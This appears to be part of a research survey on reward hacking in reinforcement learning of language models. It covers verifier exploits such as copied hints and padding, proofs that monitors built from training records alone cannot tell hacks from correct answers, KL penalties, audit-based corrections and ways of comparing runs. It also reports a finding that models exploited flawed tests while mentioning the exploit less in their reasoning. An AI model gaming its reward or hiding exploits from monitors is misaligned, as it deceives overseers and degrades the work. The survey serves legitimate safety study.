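The simplest case has one prompt, one response per group and a softmax score for each response. Leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows once it exceeds one half. Correctness may still improve for a while if acceptance rises fast enough to offset the growing hacked share. This happens with 20% correct, 30% hacked and 50% rejected, but with 30% correct, 60% hacked and 10% rejected, correctness falls. The ratio of the two accepted responses changes because ordinary gradient ascent, unlike the natural gradient, favours the more common one.

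Moya and colleagues simulated this with eight prompts, 16 responses per group and exact gradients. Acceptance started at two thirds and rose in every run. With leakage of −1 at the start, correctness rose throughout when the initial hacked share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the beginning at 50%. They then held the initial hacked share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness declined early with leakage of +1, but did not decline with leakage of −3 in the range they plotted. Two runs can therefore start with the same acceptance and hacked share but diverge in correctness because of the responses that the verifier rejects.

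### What training records leave undetermined

Under the assumptions of Moya and colleagues, even a detailed training record cannot show which accepted responses are hacks. They define the record as every prompt, response and verifier label, the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, and anything a program can compute from them, including KL distance and loss. They also assume that the verifier has no false negatives, meaning it never rejects a correct response. Any rule that labels all rejected responses wrong is therefore compatible with the verifier, however it labels the accepted ones.

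Two such rules are A, under which every accepted response is correct, and B, under which some accepted responses are hacks. If the same training code runs under each rule with the same random choices, both runs start from the same model, draw the same prompt and sample the same response. The verifier gives the same reward, so the update is the same, and so is every later step. The training records are identical because correctness does not enter the computation. An alarm computed from the record goes off in both runs or in neither, so its detection rate under B equals its false-alarm rate under A.

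We can know that hacks exist without knowing which responses are hacks. Suppose the policy gives both correct responses and hacks under rule B, and rule C swaps the two labels on every accepted response. Hacks exist under both rules, and the records are again identical. Any label a monitor gives an accepted response is right under one rule and wrong under the other. The monitor's probability of error is therefore at least one half under at least one of the rules.

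A controller that adds a correction to each update fails under the same swap. Moya and colleagues call a correction selective if the resulting update lowers the probability of hacks without lowering that of correct responses. An update that does this under B lowers the probability of correct responses under C. Since the records match, the controller applies the same correction under B and C, so it cannot be selective in both. Logging more steps or randomizing the controller does not help.

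These results rule out a guarantee that covers every compatible rule. A monitor may still succeed on some tasks, because outside knowledge can exclude some of the rules. For example, anyone who reads a math answer full of invented HTML tags can tell that something is wrong, but they use their knowledge of mathematics as well as the verifier's labels.

An assumption about the verifier's errors can also exclude rules. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a noisy verifier by how often it accepts correct answers and how often it accepts incorrect ones. In that model, training reduces wrong answers as long as the first rate is higher than the second, and verifier errors mainly slow the improvement. If this assumption held, a developer could tell from the two rates whether correctness was rising or falling. But the rates do not show which wrong answers the verifier accepts or how readily the policy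 produces them. In the language-model experiment described below, correctness collapsed even though the verifier accepted every correct answer and rejected many wrong ones.

### Regularizers that use no correctness labels

A regularizer computed from the policy and the verifier is this kind of controller, so it cannot guarantee selective control either. Moya and colleagues work through three examples.

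The KL penalty limits how much the hack probability can change. If training starts at the reference policy with acceptance p₀ and follows the exact gradient, the KL distance never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β. By Pinsker's inequality, the hack probability then stays within √(KL/2) of its value under the reference policy, which limits decreases as well as increases. With p₀ = 0.7 and β = 10, the KL distance is at most 0.03 nats, and the hack probability can move by at most about 12 percentage points. With β = 0.05, the limit is 6 nats, which allows any hack probability.

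A penalty that holds a policy near its reference can therefore preserve the reference's mistakes. Li and colleagues observed this in the multiplication task when each planted wrong answer passed on only one prompt. Training without a penalty reduced the hacked share below the starting model's level and reached 97.8% accuracy. With a penalty of β = 0.3, the hacked share returned to its starting level and accuracy was 82.1%.

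Another example from Moya and colleagues penalizes changes in the relative probability of two accepted responses. Suppose one is correct and the other wrong, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and the current policy favours the correct one nine to one. The penalty pulls the policy back towards equal odds and so increases errors. The remaining example, gradient regularization, penalizes how steeply the verifier reward changes with the parameters. That steepness also carries no information about correctness.

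Such terms can still help. A KL penalty helps when the reference policy rarely hacks and unpenalized training would make hacks common. A length penalty falls under the same result, since a program can compute it from the responses, but its designers also assume that padding does not improve a response. If that assumption is true, it excludes many of the rules under which the penalty would do harm. Determining whether a term helped in a given run requires information about correctness.

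### A correction that uses audits

Moya and colleagues also show what such information can achieve. In their method, an audit reveals whether an accepted response is correct. Let g be the gradient of acceptance and h the gradient of the hack probability, which the program estimates from the audits. The simplest correction subtracts a multiple of h from each update, but because the groups share parameters, this may also suppress correct responses. Projected audit correction instead subtracts λh⊥, where h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to g. At that moment the correction leaves the growth of acceptance unchanged, so any probability it takes from hacks goes to correct responses. The hack probability falls when

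λ‖h⊥‖² > h·g,

that is, when the correction outweighs the push that verifier reward gives to hacks.

Under stronger assumptions, the hacked share stays under control for a whole interval of training. The audits must cover every hack the policy can produce, and ‖h⊥‖²/p must stay above κq for some positive constant κ. If D is the highest value that dz/dt would take without the correction (or zero if it is never positive), then

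q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + [D/(4λκ)] · (1 − e^(−λκt)).

The contribution of the initial share decays, and what remains is smaller when the correction is stronger.

The language-model experiment used an artificial task with a planted exploit. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing digits and six digits to replace, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the last two digits right but an error earlier, so copying it was a hack that passed the verifier. Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with no KL penalty, sampling 16 responses per round. The table gives averages over five seeds on test prompts.

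| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |

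After training, acceptance varies by less than one percentage point between the methods, while correctness ranges from 2% to 98%. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took 72 audits per run on average, compared with about 293 for full auditing. To compensate for the missing labels, the program gave each hack it found four times the weight. The projection made little difference to the final result but helped earlier. After five rounds, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

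The conditions favoured the correction because the audit labels were always right and auditors could catch every type of hack. Fine-tuning had already taught the model to copy the hint, so the experiment does not show how often reinforcement learning discovers an exploit by itself. The assumption of no false negatives also matters, because if a verifier rejects some correct answers, training can eliminate them, and total correctness may fall even as hacks become rarer.

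Errors in a real test suite can have much milder effects. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Some runs earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per task, and others for passing about a hundred extra tests per task from an extended version of the benchmark. After 400 steps without a KL penalty, training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. But the two groups differed by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks, and the share of rewarded answers that failed the extra tests had barely changed during training. Training reward was higher mostly because the original tests were easier to pass, and their weakness did little measurable harm over that period. No one could have distinguished this case from the collapse in the digit task by the reward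 curves alone.

### How measures of true reward can mislead

A gold model is the cheapest substitute for the true reward. It can score every response at every checkpoint, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton could use one to draw complete overoptimization curves. But its scores are the true reward only because the experimenters define them that way. If the gold model and the proxy both overvalue length, the gold score will keep rising as the policy adds padding, and the curve will show no overoptimization. A regularizer that moves the policy towards the gold model's own bias would also appear to improve the optimum.

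A language model acting as judge has similar limits. Zhang cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates cannot reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. This holds even with a statistical correction for bias in the judge's scores.

Held-out tests check what a program does, so they do not share a reward model's bias toward certain styles, but they can still be wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded answers that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, and could confirm only 47.57% as wrong code. Counting every failure as a hack would therefore have roughly doubled the total. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because these answers cluster on a few tasks. In many other cases, the extra tests had rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, or timed out.

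Pass rates also need the same denominator to be comparable. Of all answers, 50.0% passed both the original and the extra tests, close to the 50.4% that passed in the runs trained on the extra tests. Counting only the answers that passed the original tests raises the first figure to about 82%, which makes it look far better than the second.

Human audits can catch faults in the tests, but the results depend on the auditors' rules. Zhang abandoned a first check of 24 answers because eight verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. In the next check, 6 of 20 answers labelled as wrong code had been mislabelled. As Zhang revised the written rules, the share of confirmed wrong code fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%. Human judges of open-ended answers may also share the proxy's bias, such as a preference for length. Auditors should judge the answer rather than rely on the reasoning written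 before it, which may not mention an exploit. In *Preliminary investigation* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models trained with a KL penalty still learned to exploit flawed coding tests but mentioned the exploit less in their reasoning.

Small audits also miss rare hacks. If an audit checks four accepted answers to a task and all are correct, the true hacked share could still be as high as 60%, by the usual 95% confidence bound. If it checks a hundred and all are correct, the bound is 3.6%.

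Accurate labels can also mislead if the experimenter pools them across prompts. Suppose the policy gives accepted answers to one prompt 50% of the time, and 10% of those answers are hacked. On another prompt, 10% of its answers are accepted, and 50% of those are hacked. The pooled hacked share is 17%. If training raises acceptance to 100% on both prompts without changing the hacked share on either, the pooled share rises to 30%, even though average correctness rises from 25% to 70%. Li and colleagues calculated that this effect alone would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points in their task, so they calculated the share for each prompt and averaged the results. The safest way to compare regularizers is to report correctness over all responses alongside the hacked share on each prompt.

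## Curves of true reward against KL distance

An experimenter with a held-out measure of true reward can compare two runs at the same KL distance from the reference policy instead of at the same training step. This removes differences in speed, so a regularizer that only slows training should not visibly change the curve.

### Drawing and overlaying the curves

The experimenter trains two runs with the same reference policy, proxy reward, prompts and optimizer, but includes the safety regularizer in only one. At regular intervals, the experimenter saves a checkpoint from each run. On the same held-out prompts, the experimenter then measures each checkpoint's KL distance, true reward, and proxy reward without the regularizer's contribution. The plot shows true reward against KL distance, or its square root, with one curve for each run.

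If the curves with and without the regularizer coincide, the regularizer acts as early stopping, because an earlier checkpoint of the run without it has the same true reward at the same KL distance. If the curve with the regularizer peaks higher, or falls less at the same distance, the regularizer does more than early stopping would.

The example with three responses can produce both results. For a policy stored as a table, one can calculate the whole curve, and *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) gives general formulas for how KL distance and true reward change with the strength of the penalty. Here are the average true rewards when training follows the natural gradient:

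| KL distance (nats) | No term | KL penalty, β = 0.5 | Exploit's score cut by λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 (settles here) | 0.64 |
| 2.13 | −0.21 | never reached | 0.97 |

The KL-penalized run follows the plain run's curve and stops partway along it. The corrected run is on a different curve from the start.

Real curves are noisier. In one example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The response with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" for best-of-10 (gold score 0.48), an answer about a tornado for best-of-100 (−0.34), and one about a pothole for best-of-30,000 (0.55). The rise and fall in gold score appears only in averages over many prompts. If gold scores have a variance of 1 and the experimenter scores one response from each checkpoint to each of 1,000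 prompts, the 95% interval for the difference between two checkpoints is about ±0.09. The curves could easily appear to coincide if the improvement is smaller than that, and variation between random seeds widens the interval further.

Checkpoint spacing also matters because a plain run may pass its peak within a few dozen steps. If no checkpoint falls near the peak, the experimenter will underestimate what early stopping could have achieved.

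The vertical axis has to be the true reward. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared a new algorithm with an established one by plotting reward-model score against KL distance for many penalty coefficients, and the two curves nearly coincided. The prompts were held out, but the score came from the kind of reward model that training exploits, so the plot can't show whether one algorithm produces better answers than the other at a given distance.

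Plotting the proxy reward beside the true reward still helps. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an exploit may be present from the beginning, or may raise the proxy reward without changing task quality. In both cases, the true-reward curve may never turn down. The paper also recommends reporting the two rewards separately, because the gap between them depends on the proxy's units.

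### The experiment behind the test

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this comparison in 2022. They used the prompts and models of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system from OpenAI, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The reference policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, generated pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. The researchers kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

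They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. Afterwards they shifted all scores so that the reference policy's mean score was zero.

Gao et al. acknowledge that a gold model's scores may differ from what people want and that the model may share some of the proxies' errors.

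Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes an alternative that needs no gold model. Researchers at Anthropic split their human preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimized a policy against one model, and scored it with both. According to Lambert, improvements on the first model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. This method detects errors specific to one half of the data, but it misses errors common to both, such as a preference among annotators for padded answers, which would raise both scores.

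### Formulas for the peak

Let d be the square root of the KL distance and R the gold score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that two formulas fitted their curves well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b how strongly it falls later. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then predicted the gold scores well on new data up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the reference policy.

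For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

d = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b).

With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. Halving b to 0.1 doubles the peak to 2.5 and moves it to d = 5, which raises the KL distance at the peak from 6.25 to 25 nats. Reaching the first peak takes an n of about 1,400 and reaching the second takes roughly 200 billion, so no practical experiment would reach the downturn with the better proxy.

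For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, which puts the peak at

d = exp(a/b − 1), with height b · exp(a/b − 1), or b times d.

This peak is much more sensitive to b. With a = 1, halving b from 0.5 to 0.25 moves it from d = 2.7 to d = 20 and raises its height from 1.4 to 5.0. A small error in fitting b can therefore cause a large error in the predicted peak, especially if the run ended before the curve turned down.

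Early stopping changes how far along the curve a run goes but leaves a and b the same. A term that improves the objective should raise a or lower b. In the experiment, larger proxies had smaller values of b, and in reinforcement learning a stayed almost the same across proxy sizes, so their gold scores peaked higher and at greater distances. The plot can therefore reveal a real improvement, which makes the result for the KL penalty more informative.

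The authors also worked out what retraining the proxy on fresh data should do. If a run covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and a and b stay the same, the formula becomes

R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Both the position and the height of the peak are then k times as large. They derived this from the fitted curve without testing it and expected it to fail for very short stages. It still suggests that if an intervention repaired the proxy, the overlaid curves would separate more and more as the distance grew.

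### What the KL penalty changed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several values of β. With stronger penalties, the KL distance levelled off and the gold score settled earlier. But at any given distance, they measured no difference in gold score between runs with and without the penalty. They concluded that the penalty's effect on the gold score was equivalent to early stopping. This agrees with the idealized model, in which a KL penalty changes only the timing.

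At a given KL distance, the penalized policies scored higher on the proxy reward than the unpenalized ones. This is probably because the optimum of the penalized objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance, since a policy with more proxy reward and the same KL distance would score higher on the objective. The penalty therefore discourages changes that increase KL distance without raising the proxy reward, whereas an unpenalized run may make many of them. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. The authors therefore set β to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments.

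Wang and colleagues object to KL limits in general because training still maximizes the same flawed proxy, and they would rather correct the reward.

Gao and his co-authors mostly used default hyperparameters, though they say they had seen some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to them. The comparison run was also restrained, because PPO implicitly penalizes distance from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the reference policy. They noticed that this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why. Their result therefore concerns adding a KL penalty to PPO, and doesn't establish what the penalty would do in an algorithm that lets each update change the policy more.

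### Conflicting claims and later evidence

In his book, Lambert writes that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps to get there. He gives no data for this. The 2022 experiment supports his point about extra steps, but the penalty did not reduce overoptimization by either measure. At a given distance, it made no difference to true reward, and it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Lambert could still be right about other set-ups, given the warning about hyperparameters.

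Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) later repeated parts of the experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. With a single proxy, a penalty of β = 0.2 removed the downturn but reduced performance considerably. Either the run stopped well before its peak or the penalty lowered the whole curve, and the final scores don't show which.

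*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studied how the gold reward depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The highest gain in gold reward followed a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). This held for best-of-n and for an approximation of the KL-penalized optimum, which the experimenters calculated by reweighting responses from the reference policy. The result supports the view that the peak gold reward rises as the proxy improves. But since the calculation doesn't involve training a policy, it can't test whether penalized and unpenalized runs go through equally good policies.

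The evidence most at odds with early stopping comes from Ackermann and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with preference labels from GPT-4.1 Nano. The same model judged how often the trained policy's answers beat the reference answers. Every run, including the plain one, used early stopping based on the win rate during training:

| Win rate | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
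|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularizer | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

In the last two rows, the penalized policies won 4 to 9 percentage points more often than the plain ones, but the rates should be about equal if the KL penalty only stopped the run in time. The gap may be a real case of the sensitivity that Gao and his co-authors warned about, or it may be an artifact of the experiment. The experimenters searched for the best β at each size, which gave the penalized method more attempts than the plain one. A plain run that moves quickly may also pass its best policy between two evaluations, so that early stopping misses it. A plot of win rate against KL distance, with closely spaced checkpoints, would help decide between these explanations.

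The same paper does contain such a plot for summarization, with gold scores for a one-billion-parameter model at several values of β. The paper uses the plot for a comparison with reference resets and does not discuss whether the runs without resets shared one curve. The 2022 finding has therefore been neither clearly replicated nor clearly refuted. It is the best evidence on what a KL penalty does to the curve, but it comes from one set-up.

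### Terms that raise the curve

Coste and colleagues also tested a term designed to correct the proxy. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then subtracted λ times the variance of the five scores from their average. Responses whose scores vary more therefore lose more reward. A stricter version used the lowest of the five scores.

With best-of-n, it is simple to compare methods at equal KL distance because the usual formula for the distance, log n − (n − 1)/n, depends only on n. At n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, and with 25% of labels flipped, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models. Gold scores didn't fall as KL distance increased for either of the two cautious versions. Early stopping can't account for this difference, because the ensembles follow a different curve.

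But averaging the five scores without penalizing disagreement gave much of the same benefit. In best-of-n, policies that used the plain average won 57.8% of comparisons against the single models, and those that used the variance term won 58.2%. Most of the improvement there thus seems to come from a more accurate proxy, not from the term. The term mattered more in reinforcement learning, where the win rate was 50.8% without it and 59.0% with it for the smallest proxies, and 56.2% and 63.1% for the largest. These figures compare final policies, which may lie at different KL distances, and the standard deviations are around three points. To isolate the term's effect, an experimenter should overlay its curve on that of the plain average, which is the same objective with λ = 0.

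*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses, then trains a policy on it without a KL penalty. The resulting policy moved far from the reference and still performed well against human-written responses. A policy trained on the ordinary proxy, also without a penalty, moved far too but performed badly. A large KL distance therefore does not prove reward hacking, and a tight KL limit would have excluded the good policy as well as the bad one.

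### Equal true reward does not mean equal policies

Two runs can trace the same curve while passing through different policies. In the KL-penalty experiment, the penalized policies had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized ones at the same KL distance and gold score. Identical policies would have the same average proxy reward, so these policies must have differed.

Two policies at the same point on the plot can be farther from each other than either is from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy writes good answers 90% of the time, padded answers 5% of the time and answers with invented citations 5% of the time, and that the measure of true reward treats both faults as equally bad. One run raises padding to 30% and leaves invented citations at 5%. Another raises invented citations to 30% and leaves padding at 5%. Both resulting policies have the same true reward and are 0.33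 nats from the reference, but the KL distance from one to the other is 0.45 nats.

The difference between padding and invented citations matters to users, who can skip padding but may not notice an invented citation. It also matters for further training, since one fault may keep growing after the other has levelled off. The coinciding curves support only the claim that, over the distances tested, the regularizer gave no advantage in average true reward over stopping early.

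Experimenters can check for hidden differences by measuring the KL distance between the two trained policies at matching points. If it is close to zero, the policies are similar. If it isn't, experimenters can compare the policies' rates of particular faults and their scores on separate groups of prompts.

The overlay also compares the two runs only at KL distances that both reach. A KL-penalized run that settles at 5 nats provides no evidence about what its policies would have been like at 20 nats.

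### Where KL distance misleads

KL distance works reasonably well as an axis within one method. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance. The coefficient β is a poor substitute. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) points out that the same β leads to different distances in models of different sizes. Its experiments used a controller that adjusted β to hold the KL distance near 0.15. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, β varied between 0.05 and 7.76.

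Even within one method, KL distance includes every change in the policy's probabilities, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose the reference policy begins its answers with one of eight equivalent phrases, each equally often, and the trained policy always uses the same one. If the rest of the answer does not depend on the opening, this adds log 8, or about 2.1 nats, to the KL distance without making the answers better or worse.

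*Rate or Fate?* separates the parts of the distance exactly. Let h be the probability of a wrong response under the trained policy and h₀ the same probability under the reference. Then

KL = h log(h/h₀) + (1 − h) log[(1 − h)/(1 − h₀)] + (1 − h) · KL_correct + h · KL_wrong,

where KL_correct measures how the mix of correct responses has changed and KL_wrong does the same for wrong ones. The first two terms depend on nothing but how often the two policies are right. The last two also depend on which correct and wrong responses the policies write. If the reference is wrong half the time, going from there to 20% wrong costs 0.19 nats, and so does going to 80% wrong. Even a policy that is always right needs only 0.69 nats. If that policy is 10 nats from the reference, more than 9 of them come from changes in which correct responses it writes.

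This creates a problem for one of the two signs that a term does more than stop early, a slower decline in true reward. Suppose a plain run's true reward peaks at 9 nats and then declines. A second run adds a useless term whose only effect is to fix the opening phrase early in training, which shifts the rest of its curve about 2 nats to the right. At 16 nats, the second run's policy is as good as the plain run's at 14, so its true reward seems to fall less at equal distance, but its peak is no higher. A higher peak is much stronger evidence than a slower decline because stretching or shifting the horizontal axis can't change a peak's height.

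The gold score can also be plotted against proxy reward, but this comparison has the same limitation. In the KL-penalty experiment, the curves coincide when plotted against KL distance but separate when plotted against proxy reward, because the penalized policies had more proxy reward at each distance. The peak gold score is the same in both plots.

A harmful change can also add too little KL distance to notice on the axis. Suppose the reference policy gives a dangerous response once in a million times and the trained policy gives it once in a hundred. If all other responses keep their relative probabilities, the distance is about 0.08 nats. Averaging over prompts can make a change even harder to see. If the policy moves by 5 nats on 1% of the prompts and stays the same on the others, its average distance is 0.05 nats, although its behaviour on those prompts may have changed completely.

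The result also depends on the direction in which KL distance is measured. Suppose the reference policy uses two methods of solving a problem equally often, and the trained policy uses the second only once in a million times. The usual KL distance is 0.69 nats. With the two policies swapped, it is 6.2 nats, because that direction gives much more weight to answers the reference often writes and the trained policy has almost stopped writing. *ARMOR* (2026) found such a difference in practice. The experimenters trained a 7-billion-parameter math model to its best checkpoint, just before its validation results began to decline, and continued from there with KL penalties of various strengths. Raising β sharply reduced the usual KL distance, but the distance in the other direction fell much more slowly. Two runs can therefore look equally close to the reference on the plot even though one has lost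 far more of the reference's range of answers.

Finally, the KL values on the axis depend on the estimator. Coste and colleagues measured distance in their reinforcement-learning runs with k2, half the square of the log-ratio, because the plain log-ratio (k1) is noisy and can be negative. The average of k2 is close to the KL distance only when the two policies are similar. If the log-ratio for a whole response is 17 nats, k2 is about 145. Squaring also gives extra weight to the responses that have changed most, so two policies with the same k2 value can have different KL distances. For overlaying curves from two runs, k1 or k3 is safer, with enough samples to keep the noise down, and both runs need the same estimator.

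## Varying the coefficient and the length of training

Overlaid curves cover only the KL distances that both runs reach, so they can't rule out an exploit that appears later. To find out whether a regularizer prevents hacking or postpones it, an experimenter has to train for longer and try the regularizer at several strengths.

### A grid of coefficients and training lengths

The experimenter picks a list of coefficients, such as 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and a list of training lengths, such as 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps. Each pairing of a coefficient with a length is one cell of a grid. In each cell, the experimenter trains policies from several random seeds and measures their true reward and hack rate (the share of all responses that are hacks) on held-out prompts. The hack rate isn't enough by itself, since a policy that has learned nothing may also hack rarely.

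The nonzero coefficients should increase by a roughly constant factor, because the useful range may be narrow and its order of magnitude is hard to guess. The row with a coefficient of zero provides the early-stopping baseline.

One long run with saved checkpoints can cover every training length for a given coefficient, but only if the learning rate doesn't depend on the planned length. Many training programs shrink the learning rate towards zero by the last step. The policy then stops changing at the end, whether or not it would have gone on to hack the reward, so each length needs its own run.

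Other settings that affect how soon hacking begins must stay the same throughout the grid. In coding experiments, *SimHack* (2026) found that sampling more responses per prompt can bring hacking forward, because a rare exploit turns up sooner. If a policy hacks once in 10,000 responses and each training step uses 64 prompts, the first hack takes about 20 steps on average with 8 responses per prompt and about 5 with 32. An experimenter who changed both the coefficient and the number of responses could easily attribute earlier or later hacking to the wrong one.

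The order of the problems matters too. Runs that moved from easy problems to hard ones began hacking earlier than many of the alternatives. *SimHack* suggests that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct answers are available to compete with a hack the policy has already discovered.

Whether a run finds the exploit is partly luck. If a cell's settings lead to hacking in 30% of runs, three seeds will all avoid hacking about a third of the time. With ten seeds, that happens about 3% of the time.

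### What delay and a changed optimum look like

In the three-response example, one can calculate the whole grid. The corrective term subtracts λ from the exploit's score, and it needs λ above 1 to make the good response the top scorer. Training follows the natural gradient with no KL penalty. Each cell gives the exploit's share of responses, followed by the average true reward:

| λ | Time 2 | Time 10 | Time 50 |
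|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 0.09 | 100%, −1.00 | 100%, −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 11%, 0.29 | 94%, −0.87 | 100%, −1.00 |
| 0.9 | 5%, 0.38 | 21%, 0.57 | 94%, −0.87 |
| 1.1 | 4%, 0.40 | 4%, 0.93 | 0%, 1.00 |

Hacking takes over in each of the first three rows, but later as the coefficient rises, so the regularizer only delays it. In the last row the optimum has changed, because the exploit stays rare and then disappears as training continues. At time 2, the rows for 0.9 and 1.1 are so similar that no realistic experiment could tell them apart.

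The time of onset has a simple formula here. The exploit starts with a tenth of the good response's probability, and its odds against the good response grow by a factor of exp((1 − λ)t). The two become equally common at

t = log 10 / (1 − λ) ≈ 2.3 / (1 − λ).

This gives times of 2.3 for no correction, 4.6 for λ = 0.5, 23 for λ = 0.9 and 230 for λ = 0.99. For λ of 1 or more, it never happens. A grid ending at time 50 would make λ = 0.99 look fairly safe, because the exploit's share would still be only 14%.

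Plotting 1 divided by the onset time against the coefficient gives more information from a finite grid. In this example, the points lie on a straight line that reaches zero at λ = 1, so the three onsets at 0, 0.5 and 0.9 are enough to locate the threshold. The plot for a neural network probably won't be straight, but if it is still well above zero at the largest coefficient tested, there is no sign of a threshold in that range.

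A term that only delays hacking can still be useful. At λ = 0.9 and time 10, the true reward is 0.57, above the uncorrected run's best of 0.167. To keep that gain, developers would have to stop training before the true reward falls.

Under a KL penalty, by contrast, the example without a correction has no sharp threshold. The exploit's share settles at 6% for β = 1 and at 82% for β = 0.25. The row for β = 1 becomes flat, yet the unpenalized run passes through the same policy at time 1. So to show that a regularizer beats early stopping, a flat row must also have a higher true reward than the best value anywhere in the row for β = 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's sweep of β produced flat rows of this kind, with no gain over stopping early.

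### Why short runs mislead

Suppose the hack rate after an amount of compute C is

A / (1 + M/C).

A is the ceiling that the rate approaches in a very long run, and M is the compute at which it has covered half the distance. A term that delays hacking raises M, whereas one that changes the optimum should lower A. Take a run with no term (A = 0.9, M = 1), one with a delaying term (A = 0.9, M = 10) and one with an optimum-changing term (A = 0.1, M = 1):

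| Compute | No term | Delaying term | Optimum-changing term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 8% | 5% |
| 2 | 60% | 15% | 7% |
| 10 | 82% | 45% | 9% |
| 100 | 89% | 82% | 10% |

At C = 1, both terms appear to nearly solve the problem. If the experimenter grades 200 responses from each run, the 95% interval for the difference between 8% and 5% is about ±5 percentage points, so they can't tell the two terms apart. At C = 100, the delaying term has lost almost all of its benefit.

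The two terms look alike early on because the hack rate is close to (A/M) · C when C is much smaller than M. A short run can therefore be used to estimate only the ratio of A to M, which is 0.09 for the delaying term and 0.1 for the other, even though their ceilings differ by a factor of nine.

A short run can even rank the terms in the wrong order, so a developer who kept the one with the least hacking could choose the worse one. If the delaying term were ten times stronger, with M = 100, its hack rate at C = 1 would be 0.9%, compared with 5% for the term that changes the optimum. Its rate would stay lower until C reached about 11, and would be 45% at C = 100.

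Doubling the length of training is an easy check. If the hack rate grows by a factor g when the compute doubles, this formula implies that the shorter run had reached a fraction 2/g − 1 of its ceiling. For the delaying term, the rate rises from 8.2% at C = 1 to 15% at C = 2, so g is 1.83 and the fraction is 9%. The estimated ceiling is therefore 90%, which is correct. But the estimate is sensitive to small measurement errors. A measurement of 13% instead of 15% at C = 2 would have lowered the estimated ceiling to about 32%.

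*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used this check on a change of training data. Models trained on easier coding problems hacked less and kept more of their performance gains, but they might only have been learning more slowly, so that 400 steps were too few for hacking to reach its full extent. The experimenters extended all the runs on easy problems to 800 steps. Hack rates and performance were nearly identical at the two lengths, with no statistically significant difference. If the formula above applied, a hack rate that grew by less than 5% when training doubled would already have been at 90% or more of its ceiling at 400 steps.

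This is good evidence against a simple delay, but only up to 800 steps. The formula assumes that hacking has one source and grows smoothly. A policy might start using a different exploit at step 2,000, and nothing in the first 800 steps would predict it.

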